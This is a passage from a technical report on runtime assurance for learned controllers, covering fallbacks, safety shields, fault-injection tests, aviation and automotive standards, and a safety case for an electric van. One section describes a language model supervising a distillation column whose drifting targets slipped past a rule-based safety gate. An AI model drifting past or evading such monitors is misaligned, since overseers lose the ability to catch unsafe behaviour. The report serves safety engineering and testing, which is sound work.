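The formula assumes that the test finds every fault. If it misses one kind in ten, for instance because it checks that the fallback issues a braking command but not that the brakes respond, the missed faults accumulate at a rate of one per million hours. Over a working life of 50,000 hours, they make the fallback unavailable about 2.5% of the time on average, five times as much as the faults the test was designed to find. The test should therefore exercise the whole chain from the sensor through the monitor and switch to the actuator, as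 well as the fallback's own power supply.

Routine tests find parts that have broken since the last test, but not mistakes in the original design. Both of Ariane's units were working at lift-off, and repeating the same check on the launch pad would not have revealed that a number would soon become too large.

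## Training and testing the complete system

An engineer can train the learned controller with the fallback active, or train it alone in simulation and add the fallback before the first real drive. This choice affects how often the fallback has to intervene in service. The more often it intervenes, the more the system's safety depends on the fallback's proof and the assumptions in that proof.

### Training with the fallback active

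A robot that learns by trial and error can break itself or injure someone. An active fallback replaces dangerous commands before they reach the motors, so the network can learn on real hardware.

Shielding can also help the network learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared simulated agents with and without a shield that blocks actions whose risk exceeds a set limit. In a world with lava, agents with risk limits of 1% and 0.1% scored well early in training and had few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable score but kept having accidents throughout training. In a pursuit game, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid its pursuer.

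*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a safety filter need not reduce performance, although many engineers expect it to because the network can't explore freely. The paper's ideal filter passes every safe command unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one. Whatever the network outputs, the filtered result is a safe controller, so it can't score higher than the best safe controller. The best safe controller never triggers the filter, so training can still find it. The best achievable score is therefore the same with the filter as under a strict safety constraint.

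Oh and colleagues tested this on a simulated car that had to reach a goal between pillars or circle quickly inside a walled square. With a filter that simulated a stop before accepting each command, the car broke no constraint in any of five training runs per task. Another filter, which relied on a learned estimate of safety, allowed some violations, but fewer than either method without a filter. Final scores matched or exceeded those of the unfiltered methods.

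The theorem requires that the filter block no safe commands and that the same filter stay on after training. In practice, a filter that relies on a real fallback with a small recoverable set blocks many safe commands. The filter must stay on because, during training, an unsafe proposal gets the same score as the safe command that replaces it. A network can therefore reach the best possible score even if it would crash at every corner without the filter.

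### Controllers that depend on the fallback

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured how often such dependence develops in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 controllers on three simulated tasks. One was balancing a pendulum, and the other two were docking one spacecraft with another, in two or three dimensions, under a speed limit that fell as they got closer. The study used two learning algorithms and four types of runtime assurance, with ten random seeds for each combination. Each finished controller was then run 100 times with the fallback on and 100 with it off.

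The table gives the success rates for one of the learning algorithms, with a monitor that simulates the fallback.

| Task | Penalty for interventions in training | Success with fallback on | Success with fallback off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in 2D | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in 2D | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in 3D | No | 50% | 44% |
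| Docking in 3D | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Dependence is clearest in the 2D docking task. It varied with the random seed, so two controllers trained the same way could differ. Hamilton and colleagues found that a penalty for each intervention made dependence less likely, but in 2D docking it only narrowed the gap. The penalty was small, at 0.001 per step over at most 1,000 steps, so its total could never exceed the penalty for a single crash. They did not test how the size of the penalty affects dependence.

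When tested without a fallback, the most reliable controllers were those trained without one and penalised for each violation. If the fallback must be active during training, Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising interventions and using a Simplex switch with a recoverable set computed in advance. They suggest that a switch works better than a filter because it intervenes only at the last moment, which gives the network more varied experience.

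The data recorded at each intervention also affects what the controller learns. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, trained pendulum controllers in two ways. In one, the fallback replaced each unrecoverable command and the network learned from the replacement. In the other, the network learned from its own bad command with a large penalty, and the fallback then ended the run safely. In 1,000 test runs, the controllers trained on replacements issued an unrecoverable command every time, after about 15 steps on average, while the penalised controllers never did. A network trained only on corrected commands gets no examples of what it should avoid. However, Hamilton's pendulum controllers showed no such dependence, so the effect also varies with the training setup.

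The more often a learned controller relies on its fallback, the less safe the complete system is, even if the fallback stays the same. Suppose the fallback fails on 1 activation in 1,000. If the controller triggers it once in 1,000 hours, the system fails about once in a million hours. If the controller triggers it once an hour, the system fails about once in 1,000 hours.

*Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that frequent or large corrections by a safety filter can take a system far from its intended behaviour, because the filter puts its constraints ahead of the task. For controllers that learn from recorded examples, the paper proposes alternating between training steps that improve performance and blocks of steps that move the controller's commands towards the nearest safe ones. This avoids combining safety and performance in a weighted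 sum, whose best weight differs from problem to problem.

Whichever method they choose, engineers should run the finished controller through the same simulated tests with the fallback on and off. A large difference in success shows that the controller depends on the fallback.

### Retraining after an intervention

In the original Simplex design, the fallback kept control until someone re-enabled the main controller, which would then make the same mistake again. Neural Simplex corrects the network while the fallback controls the plant. The network keeps proposing commands, but they are only simulated, and any that would have taken the plant out of the recoverable set gets a large penalty. The learning algorithm updates the network after every step, and control returns to the network once the plant is safely away from the trigger boundary.

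Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the fallback took over in 456 and controlled the rover for a total of about 71,000 steps, which produced the same number of updates. They then tested the network alone from 1,000 starting points.

| Updates after initial training | Runs with an unrecoverable command | Runs that ran out of time | Runs that reached the target |
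|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| 71,000 | 8 | 22 | 970 |

These 71,000 updates helped more than three million further steps of ordinary training, probably because the updates concentrated on situations the rover actually met.

A second test used a simulated artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. No controller can take insulin back out of the body, so the fallback can only switch off the pump. Phan and colleagues deliberately undertrained the network, which reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterward. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs with retraining and in none of the remaining 9,600.

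As with any retraining, the fallback's proof still holds after an update, but the network needs new tests. An update can make the network worse, as when the rover ran out of time more often after 20,000 and 50,000 updates than before. The simulation used to evaluate the network's commands can also be wrong. If it models a dry road when a wet one caused the intervention, the network will learn from false predictions. A more cautious engineer would record the interventions, retrain the network away from the vehicle and test the new version before releasing it.

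### Reporting how often the fallback acts

A car that stays parked commits no safety violations, but it also completes no trips. A violation rate therefore means little unless it is reported with how often the fallback acts and what share of tasks the system completes.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, February 2026) describes controllers trained for plants whose equations of motion were unknown. The shield learned a statistical model of the plant, including how uncertain the model was. It accepted a command only if a simple backup controller would still, with high probability, return the plant to a region known to be safe. At the end of training, the measured probability of staying safe was 1.000 in all ten environments, averaged over five runs each. Violations did occur early in training, before the model was accurate,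 and the network remained unsafe without the shield.

One of the ten environments was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should hop forward without falling. The shield intervened at every step, and the robot collected the full bonus of 1,000 points for staying upright and nothing for moving forward. In effect, the test measured the backup controller, not the network. Goodall attributes this to the quality of the backup and the small region in which it is known to work. The formal guarantee for Hopper was also weaker than the measured result. It allowed a risk of one in 10,000 per step, which adds up to 10% over a run of 1,000 steps.

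*Learning When to Act* (2026) reports a similar case with controllers trained to choose both a command and the time until the next one. When the researchers fixed the timing for a pendulum, the fallback acted on 80.6% of steps, and the system behaved much like the conventional controller it was supposed to improve on.

The command that a shield substitutes for an unsafe one can determine whether the system finishes its task. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to cross a small grid, then put new obstacles on its usual path. The agent hit the obstacles when it had no shield. A shield that replaced every unsafe move with a stop kept the agent safe but left it stuck in front of an obstacle forever.

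Their predictive shield looks for the best safe move instead. It simulates moves from the nearby cells, correcting unsafe ones as it would in reality, and uses the results to update a temporary copy of the agent's scores for each move. The agent then uses these scores to pick its next move. With no look-ahead, the agent still got caught in a loop. Looking one step ahead, it reached the goal in about 6% more steps than the minimum. Each step took 1.15 seconds to compute, which rose to 1.76 seconds when looking two steps ahead.

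In another grid, a gate on the route opened at the third step. The shield that only stops the agent did best, because waiting happened to be the right choice. Jin and colleagues note that if the gate had stayed closed until step seven or later, the agent should have gone around. Their method reaches the best path only if the obstacles don't move. An obstacle that can move one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells by the third predicted step, more than half of their grid.

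For each test or month of service, the developer should report violations, fallback activations per hour, the share of time under the fallback and the share of tasks completed. It also helps to estimate how many activations were necessary by replaying each one in simulation with the learned controller left in charge. If the plant stays recoverable in the replay, the activation was unnecessary, assuming the simulation model is accurate.

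### A watchdog on a small vehicle

The Johns Hopkins team that built the verified fallback for aircraft later built a similar one for road vehicles. *A Safety Fallback Controller for Improved Collision Avoidance* (Genin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2023) describes tests in simulation and on a one-fifth-scale vehicle, among pedestrians and other vehicles. The main planner, which is partly learned, adds smoothness, progress and distance from obstacles into a single score. This rule is compensatory, and the planner sometimes accepted a much smaller safety margin in return for progress, which could lead to a collision when there was noise in the system.

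The watchdog intervenes only when the vehicle has few commands left that would still let it avoid a collision. Genin and colleagues report that it significantly reduced collisions in demanding simulations. If a proof rules out collisions, none should occur while its premises hold. An assessor should therefore identify which premise failed in each remaining collision. For example, a command may have been late, or an obstacle may have moved faster than the proof's speed limit for obstacles.

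### What a count of interventions can hide

*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) shows that even an accurate count of interventions needs interpretation. In a simulated distillation column, a language model set purity targets every five minutes, and a conventional controller operated the flows. Before each new target took effect, a rule-based gate copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked nine constraints. If the copy violated one, the gate kept the last target it had accepted.

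The language model's error was about a third of a standard predictive controller's when the column had to move to a new operating point, but about ten times the standard controller's when the column only had to absorb a disturbance.

In 200 gated runs, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, or about 32%. That looks like the record of a reckless controller, but 534 of the 590 had a different cause. The operator's purity target sat exactly on a safety limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. Rosenthal sorted the interventions by their effect:

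| Effect of the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a proposal that departed from the operator's target | 318 |
| Replaced the operator's target with the same target | 221 |
| Ended the run because no accepted target existed yet | 51 |

Fifty of the 51 ended runs came from one operating point, where the gate rejected the operator's target at the first step of every run. The column behaved well there without the gate. A small gap between the target and the limit or an approved starting target would have prevented these rejections.

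The gate also missed the beginning of the most serious failure. At one operating point, the language model without the gate began proposing the column's current purity as the new target in 6 of 10 runs. As the column drifted, the target followed. Each proposal looked safe for the next 30 minutes, so the gate accepted the early ones and stepped in only when the column came close to a limit. The gate reduced the worst error from 11.5 to 0.77, but the last accepted target had already drifted, so the fallback held the column at the wrong purity. In one run, the gate blocked the language model's proposal to return to the correct target. A one-line change to the model's instructions stopped the drift in all 10 runs.

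The gate caught 100% of violations, but the test used the gate's own predictions to decide which proposals were unsafe. Rosenthal therefore warns against reading this as a success. A test needs a separate criterion, such as the plant's later behaviour. The gate also had a perfect model because it used a copy of the simulation it was protecting, and no such model exists for a real plant.

### Testing by injecting faults

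A good learned controller rarely triggers the fallback, so ordinary driving tests it very little. The tester has to cause failures deliberately, by replacing the network's output or corrupting its inputs. The tester can begin in simulation, then repeat the most informative cases on a track with a soft target. The examples below use the car approaching a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second, with a trigger distance of 42.5 metres.

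| Fault to inject | How to inject it | Result to require |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous command | Full acceleration towards the lorry, then random and reversed commands | The car stops before the lorry |
| Frozen output | Repeat the network's last command indefinitely | The fallback takes over no later than at the trigger boundary |
| Late output | Delay commands to just before and just after the deadline, then alternate between the two | The fallback acts at the deadline, without rapid switching |
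| Invalid output | Send nothing, or a value that is not a number | The monitor rejects the command and the fallback acts |
| Sensor loss | Disconnect the distance sensor, then freeze its last reading | The monitor detects the fault within the stated time, and the fallback stops the car without that sensor |
| Awkward handover to the fallback | Hand over with the wheels turned and the throttle open | The car stays within its lane and stops in time |
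| Return to the network | Give control back after a long intervention | The network's first command passes the trigger test, and the fallback doesn't have to act again at once |

A frozen sensor deserves particular attention because its readings look normal. If the distance reading freezes for half a second, the car is ten metres closer to the lorry than the monitor's data shows.

The starting states matter as much as the faults. A test that begins 100 metres from the lorry is easy to pass, so the tester should place the car at the trigger boundary, at several speeds, with the heaviest load and the most worn brakes that the design permits. In simulation, the tester can also start the car slightly outside the recoverable set. If the fallback succeeds there too, the set is smaller than it needs to be and the car is giving up performance unnecessarily.

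Testers should record how much room is left in each test, because a near miss can reveal a fault even when the car stops in time. Suppose the network holds the car's speed constant at the trigger boundary instead of accelerating. With the full permitted delay of 0.3 seconds, the car needs 39.3 metres to stop, so at least 3.2 metres should remain. If only one metre remains, the brakes or the delay must be worse than assumed in the proof, and the same car would have hit the lorry under full acceleration.

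The tester should also run the system in dense but harmless traffic, without injected faults. The activations in these runs show how often the fallback will disturb normal operation.

### How many activations are enough

If the fallback fails with probability p each time, the chance of no failure in N independent activations is (1 − p)ᴺ. A 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

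(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/N.

Showing that the fallback works at least 99.9% of the time takes about 3,000 activations without a failure. If one activation fails, the total rises to about 4,740. If the fault is repaired, the count must restart from zero, because the earlier activations tested a different system.

Waiting for the fallback to activate naturally can take a long time. If each car needs its fallback once every 1,000 hours, collecting 3,000 activations takes three million hours of driving, or 300 days for a fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day. Injecting a fault every five minutes on a test track produces the same number in 250 hours.

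The faster method gives a bound that holds only for situations like those in the test, occurring in the same proportions. If only 300 of the 3,000 activations took place on wet roads, the upper bound for wet roads alone is 1%. Repeating one starting state 3,000 times in a deterministic simulator counts as a single activation. Retraining the network can also change the states in which it hands over the car, so natural activations recorded before retraining may no longer be representative. Tests spread over the whole trigger boundary are less affected by this than tests based on where one network tends to hand over.

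Even if fallbacks are 99.9% reliable, a fleet that needs them 10,000 times a year could still have ten failures in that time. Claims of higher reliability have to rest on the proof. Tests are better used to check the proof's premises, such as the braking rate and the delay, which engineers can measure directly in every activation.

### The F-16 that recovered itself

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has worked outside the laboratory. US Air Force F-16s began carrying it in autumn 2014, and less than two years later it rescued an unconscious student pilot over Arizona. Hobbs and colleagues report that the student had been turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity and more than 400 knots.

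The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called for a recovery as the student passed 12,500 feet and again at 11,000. A recorded voice in the student's cockpit also warned of the low altitude. The calls and the warning had no effect because they relied on the pilot to act. Auto GCAS began its recovery at about the time of the instructor's third call, at 9,000 feet. The aircraft had been losing at least 900 feet per second on average, and at that rate it would have lost the remaining height, less than 3,000 feet, in about three seconds.

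The rescue shows that a monitor and a simple manoeuvre can save an aircraft whose main controller has stopped working, but not how reliably they do so. Measuring reliability would require counting the dives the system stopped, the dives it should have stopped, and the times it pulled up unnecessarily. A small number of rescues is also weak statistical evidence. Even twenty in a row without a miss would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14%, at 95% confidence.

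The F-16's main controller was a person, and its fallback had several advantages over one that protects a learned controller. A pilot learns to fly without relying on Auto GCAS, whereas a network trained with a fallback may routinely propose dangerous commands. As with Autoland, losing the pilot did not damage the fallback's equipment. The ground also doesn't move, so the monitor doesn't have to recognise it in a camera image or predict its motion. An engineer who cites the F-16 in support of a learned controller should show that the new system hands over no more often than pilots do, in states that are no harder to recover from, and with the fallback's equipment still working.

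## Meeting the standards and arguing the safety case

The developer of a learned controller has to persuade someone else, usually a regulator or an independent assessor, that the proofs and tests show the controller is acceptably safe. Standards set out what evidence to provide. Most are voluntary until a law, a regulator or a customer makes them binding, and those written for machine learning are new or still in draft in late 2026.

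### Aviation

The standard closest to the monitor-and-fallback design is ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), usually called F3269. It offers runtime assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance for functions not developed to traditional aerospace standards. ASTM requires the parts around the complex function (the monitor, switch and fallback) to meet the design assurance level that the safety assessment gives them, and sets requirements for finding the safe boundaries. The 2017 edition covered only unmanned aircraft, while the current one covers aircraft in general.

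Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) concluded from the earlier edition of F3269 that a learned component may still behave unexpectedly, but the architecture keeps this from affecting the system's safety. That follows only if the monitor detects the danger and the fallback still works. Following F3269 also does not guarantee approval. The group that explained the reasoning behind the 2021 revision (Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues) included an FAA engineer, but an applicant still has to convince the authority that a particular aircraft is safe.

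The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. In aviation, each software or hardware item has a level based on the harm its errors could cause. Level A covers catastrophic failures, B hazardous ones and C major ones, down to E for those with no safety effect. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA says it will initially accept no learned items at level A or B on aircraft. Developers also may not reduce the level inside a learned constituent, for example by splitting a level C function between two networks and developing each to level D.

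EASA's concept paper lists monitoring a learned component's output, with recovery through a traditional backup, as a way to reduce the risk that remains when nobody can fully explain or assure the network. The developer has to assess the backup and, where necessary, show that it is independent of the network.

None of this is binding law yet. EASA published its first proposed AI rules, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded to them by September (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a third issue of the concept paper for comment, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no human present.

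The industry's own standard for learned components is late. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now gives 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft.

The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment, and only up to level C on aircraft, so a developer can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for a higher level. Reinforcement learning, which produced many of the controllers described so far, is left to a second issue, and EUROCAE does not expect even its analysis of the gaps until June 2027. A developer who wants to fly such a controller before then has no finished standard for the controller itself, which makes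 the case for the monitor and fallback more important.

### Road vehicles

ISO 26262 (2018) covers dangers from malfunctions in a car's electronics, such as a short circuit or a software bug. It grades safety requirements from ASIL A to ASIL D, the strictest, by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well a driver could control it. ISO 21448 (2022) covers dangers that arise when everything works as designed, for example when a detector misses a lorry because its training data contained few like it.

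A braking computer developed to ASIL D can meet every requirement of ISO 26262 and still let the vehicle hit a lorry that its sensor cannot pick out. That hazard falls under ISO 21448, as does the Cruise collision, which involved no malfunction. The developer therefore needs evidence under both standards for the monitor and fallback as well as for the network.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both to machine learning. It requires developers to argue, with evidence, that the learned component meets the safety requirements they have given it, and it treats monitors and redundancy as ways to make those requirements achievable. UL 4600, first published in 2020 for vehicles without a driver, requires the developer to write a safety case that addresses a long list of topics and to have it independently assessed, but it doesn't prescribe a particular architecture.

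UN rules, which are binding in the countries that apply them, specify the fallback's behaviour directly. Regulation 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. If the system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum-risk manoeuvre no earlier than ten seconds after the prompt, slowing in its lane at no more than about 4 metres per second squared. Stopping at that rate from the maximum speed of 130 kilometres per hour takes nine seconds and 163 metres, so sensing and steering must keep working for about 19 seconds after the prompt. After a severe failure, the car may begin the manoeuvre at once and brake harder.

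Regulation 157 does not cover cars without a driver. The UN's forum for vehicle rules was due to vote in June 2026 on broader automated-driving regulations based on the manufacturer's safety case and safety management.

### Industrial systems and the EU AI Act

IEC 61508 (2010) is the general standard for electronic safety systems, and many industries have derived their own standards from it. It leaves little room for learning inside the safety function. Its tables recommend against using artificial intelligence for fault correction above the lowest of the four safety integrity levels, a problem that a fixed, deterministic fallback avoids.

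ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report without binding requirements, classifies uses of AI by their relation to the safety function. One category covers AI that makes decisions within the safety function. A learned controller with a separate fallback belongs to another category, in which the AI is outside the safety function but can affect how often that function has to act. ISO and IEC are developing TS 22440 to turn this guidance into requirements.

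Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness, but sets no integrity level for them and does not require a proof. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems were to start applying in August 2026, but in June the Council of the EU gave its final approval to changes in the Act, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in the electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts.

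For cars and aircraft, the EU has to carry Article 15's requirements over into the rules for each sector, because the article does not apply directly. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

### Putting the strictest requirement on the fallback

These schemes all let the developer relax the requirement on one of two independent parts if either part can prevent an accident and the other meets the strictest requirement. This makes runtime assurance attractive. The schemes differ in how far the developer may relax the requirement. In the table, ARP4754B is the standard for developing aircraft systems, and EASA's concept paper refers to it.

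| Scheme | Monitor and fallback | Lowest requirement on the learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262, for an ASIL D requirement | ASIL D | Ordinary quality management, with no ASIL |
| ARP4754B, for a catastrophic failure | Level A | Level C |
| IEC 61508 | Integrity level set by the risk reduction needed | No integrity level, but a limit on the reliability the developer may claim |

The automotive rule is the most lenient, but it relaxes only the measures against mistakes in development. The targets for random hardware failures do not change, and the developer still has to test the combined system to the original level. The fallback must also meet the safety requirement by itself, and the developer has to analyse every way the two parts could fail together.

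When the combined failure would be catastrophic, ARP4754B requires at least level C for the second part, which is also the highest level EASA will accept for a learned item. A learned flight controller at level C with a fallback at level A therefore satisfies both limits. A network with no assurance, which F3269 allows for, would satisfy neither ARP4754B nor EASA's guidance in that role, although it may be acceptable in a small drone whose crash would do less harm.

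Under IEC 61508, a developer who treats the main controller as an ordinary control system rather than a safety system may not claim a dangerous failure rate below one per 100,000 hours, however good the controller is. At that claimed rate, if the tolerable accident rate is one per 100 million hours, the fallback may fail on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. If the learned controller actually needs the fallback once every 1,000 hours, the fallback may fail on only 1 in 100,000 demands. It would also have to act about nine times a year in a plant that never stops. The standard classes any system with more than one demand a year as high-demand and sets its limits in failures per hour rather than per demand.

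The controller's own quality therefore still matters, and regulators continue to ask about it. EASA lets a backup make up for gaps in explaining the network or assuring its training, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or in protection against attack. The developer must also use the network's test results to estimate cautiously how often it will fail, though EASA admits that connecting such probabilities to a safety analysis is still difficult. If the developer relies on redundancy, EASA also expects a check that the redundant parts make uncorrelated errors.

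The relaxed requirement does not apply to a neural network inside the monitor, such as one that detects the lorry, because that network is part of the safety function.

### A safety case for a learned braking controller

A safety case sets out the argument from the evidence to the conclusion in a form that others can challenge. Bloomfield and colleagues build theirs from claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is an assertion about the system, and an argument explains why evidence or smaller claims support it. The case should label any unsupported claim as an assumption.

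Consider an electric van with a learned controller for throttle and brakes. It carries parts along a fenced road in a port, in dry weather, at up to 20 metres per second. Its fallback brakes at 6 metres per second squared after at most 0.3 seconds. With the measurement errors assumed earlier for the car and the lorry, the trigger distance is again 45.4 metres. The top claim could be:

*On this road, in dry weather and at up to 20 metres per second, the van hits a stationary vehicle in its lane no more than once in 100 million hours.*

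An assessor can test the precise claim, unlike "The van is safe", because it specifies where it applies and which accident it concerns. Seven smaller claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Doubt to raise |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint: staying clear of stationary vehicles prevents the collisions in the top claim | Hazard analysis and a survey of the road | A parked trailer may overhang the lane from outside it |
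| Safe state: the van can stand in its lane without creating a worse danger | Traffic study, parking-brake test on the steepest slope, recovery plan | A loaded lorry behind may need longer to stop |
| Proof: from every state in the recoverable set, full braking stops the van in time | Machine-checked proof, including one that the command stays within its limits | A full load and worn pads may reduce braking below 6 m/s² |
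| Trigger: the monitor hands over at 45.4 metres or earlier at full speed | Calculation of the distance, worst-case delay on the actual computer | Someone may have measured the delay while the network was idle |
| Sensing: the monitor detects every stationary vehicle from 60 metres, within the stated errors | Trials of a separate detector, counted by vehicle | An empty flatbed trailer is low and reflects little |
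| Independence: no single fault disables both the network's braking and the fallback | Analysis of shared parts, fault injection | Both may read the same wheel-speed sensors |
| Tests: the complete van behaves as the proof and the trigger calculation predict | 3,000 varied activations without a failure, with the remaining distance recorded | One smooth test track may not represent the port's surface |

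Bloomfield and colleagues call such doubts defeaters and distinguish two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false, such as a test in which the van hit the target. An undercutting defeater removes the reason for believing the claim, which may still be true. The doubt about worn pads is undercutting, because the proof remains valid for a van that brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

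The engineer could answer it by measuring the braking of a fully loaded van with pads at their replacement limit. If the van decelerates at only 5 metres per second squared, the trigger has to move out to 53.1 metres. The monitor detects vehicles at 60 metres, so the sensing claim still holds, but the tests are no longer valid because they started from the old boundary. At 4 metres per second squared, the trigger would lie at 64.5 metres, beyond the proven detection range, and the van would have to drive more slowly. One brake measurement can therefore affect four of the seven claims, and the safety case should record these links so that anyone who updates one number knows to check the others.

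The argument also needs a claim that the seven claims are enough, which Bloomfield and colleagues call a side claim. Safety cases often leave it out of the diagram to save space. An assessor can test it by trying to describe an accident in which all seven claims are true. For instance, if a lorry stops in the lane and then reverses towards the van, the van may hit it even though every calculation for a stationary vehicle was right. The developer can forbid reversing on that road or add the reversing speed to the proof.

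**Does the evidence support the number in the top claim?** Suppose that the network triggers the fallback at most once in 1,000 hours and that every activation is a real emergency. To meet the top claim, the whole chain from sensor to brakes must then fail on no more than 1 activation in 100,000. The 3,000 successful tests support a failure rate of only 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. The proof and separate evidence for each of its premises must make up the remaining factor of 100. If the developer can't show, for example, that the detector misses few enough vehicles, the top claim should be weakened to what the evidence supports.

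### Updating the learned controller

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the fallback's proof remains valid when the learned controller is retrained, which saves the van's developer a great deal of work. It also remains valid if the developer switches to a different type of network or another supplier's, as long as the commands still pass through the same monitor.

The top claim is less secure because it also depends on how often the network triggers the fallback. If the new version triggers it once in 300 hours, the accident rate could more than triple even though the proof still holds. To show with 95% confidence that the activation rate is still below one in 1,000 hours, the developer needs about 3,000 hours of representative driving without an activation. A small fleet can manage that, and it is far less driving than demonstrating the top claim directly would take.

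Other updates look just as harmless but reach further.

| Change | What the developer must reopen |
|---|---|
| Retrained network, same inputs, outputs and computer | Activation rate and tests of the complete van |
| Larger network on a computer it shares with the fallback | Timing, trigger and independence as well |
| Network begins to use the monitor's detector | Independence |
| Retrained detector inside the monitor | Sensing, and every test that relied on it |
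| New tyres, brake pads or a heavier load | Braking rate, proof values, trigger and tests |
| Different sensor or a new mounting position | Sensing, trigger and shared causes of failure |
| Higher speed, rain or a new road | All seven claims |

In the last row, raising the van's speed by a quarter, to 25 metres per second, increases the trigger distance by almost half, to 66.9 metres. The formula and theorem still hold, but there is no evidence that the monitor can detect anything that far away.

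Regulators constrain how developers classify changes. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA as ruling out learning during operation for now. Learning has to take place offline, and new versions enter service through a controlled and documented process. A Neural Simplex design that retrains in flight would therefore have to be limited to recording data. EASA's concept paper adds that the agency may need new criteria for which changes to a learned component count as significant. For road vehicles, UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to manage software updates and determine whether each one affects an approved function.

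A developer can prepare for this by agreeing before approval on what later updates may change. The safety case would list the files that may change, the interface and computing resources that must stay fixed, and the tests that every new version must pass. An assessor can then check an update against the list instead of rereading the whole case.

### Field data that should trigger a review

EASA expects the applicant to decide before entry into service what data to record, and to set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods for it. The applicant uses this data to check that the design assumptions still hold and to notice when a safety margin is shrinking. The records should include near misses, and the developer can rerun the original safety assessment with them. UL 4600 similarly uses safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the safety case.

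For the van, a single event is enough to reopen the case if it contradicts a premise:

- The van brakes at less than 6 metres per second squared in a full stop.
- The delay from measurement to braking exceeds 0.3 seconds.
- The monitor first detects a stationary vehicle at less than 60 metres on a clear stretch of road.
- The van stops with less room to spare than the calculation allows.
- The learned controller remains in charge outside the operating domain, for example in rain.
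- One fault impairs both the network and the fallback, even if nothing happens.

None of these requires an accident. If a van brakes at 5.5 metres per second squared on an empty road, that disproves the premise just as a collision with a lorry would, and the developer should not let a thousand better stops offset it.

The activation rate is a statistical claim, so some variation is normal. At one activation per 1,000 hours, a fleet would average ten in 10,000 hours. If activations are independent, 16 or more would occur by chance only about 5% of the time, so 16 is a reasonable threshold for a review. A sudden fall to zero also needs an explanation, because it could mean either that the network has improved or that the monitor has stopped working.

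The fleet's data can't reveal every failure by itself. A vehicle that the monitor missed leaves no activation in the log, especially if the network braked for it. The developer has to look for such cases by comparing the monitor's detections with the network's and with recordings that people have checked. The regulator may ask about this too. In a paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will, after deployment, detect and manage declining performance, changes in the data, attacks and unexpected behaviour.
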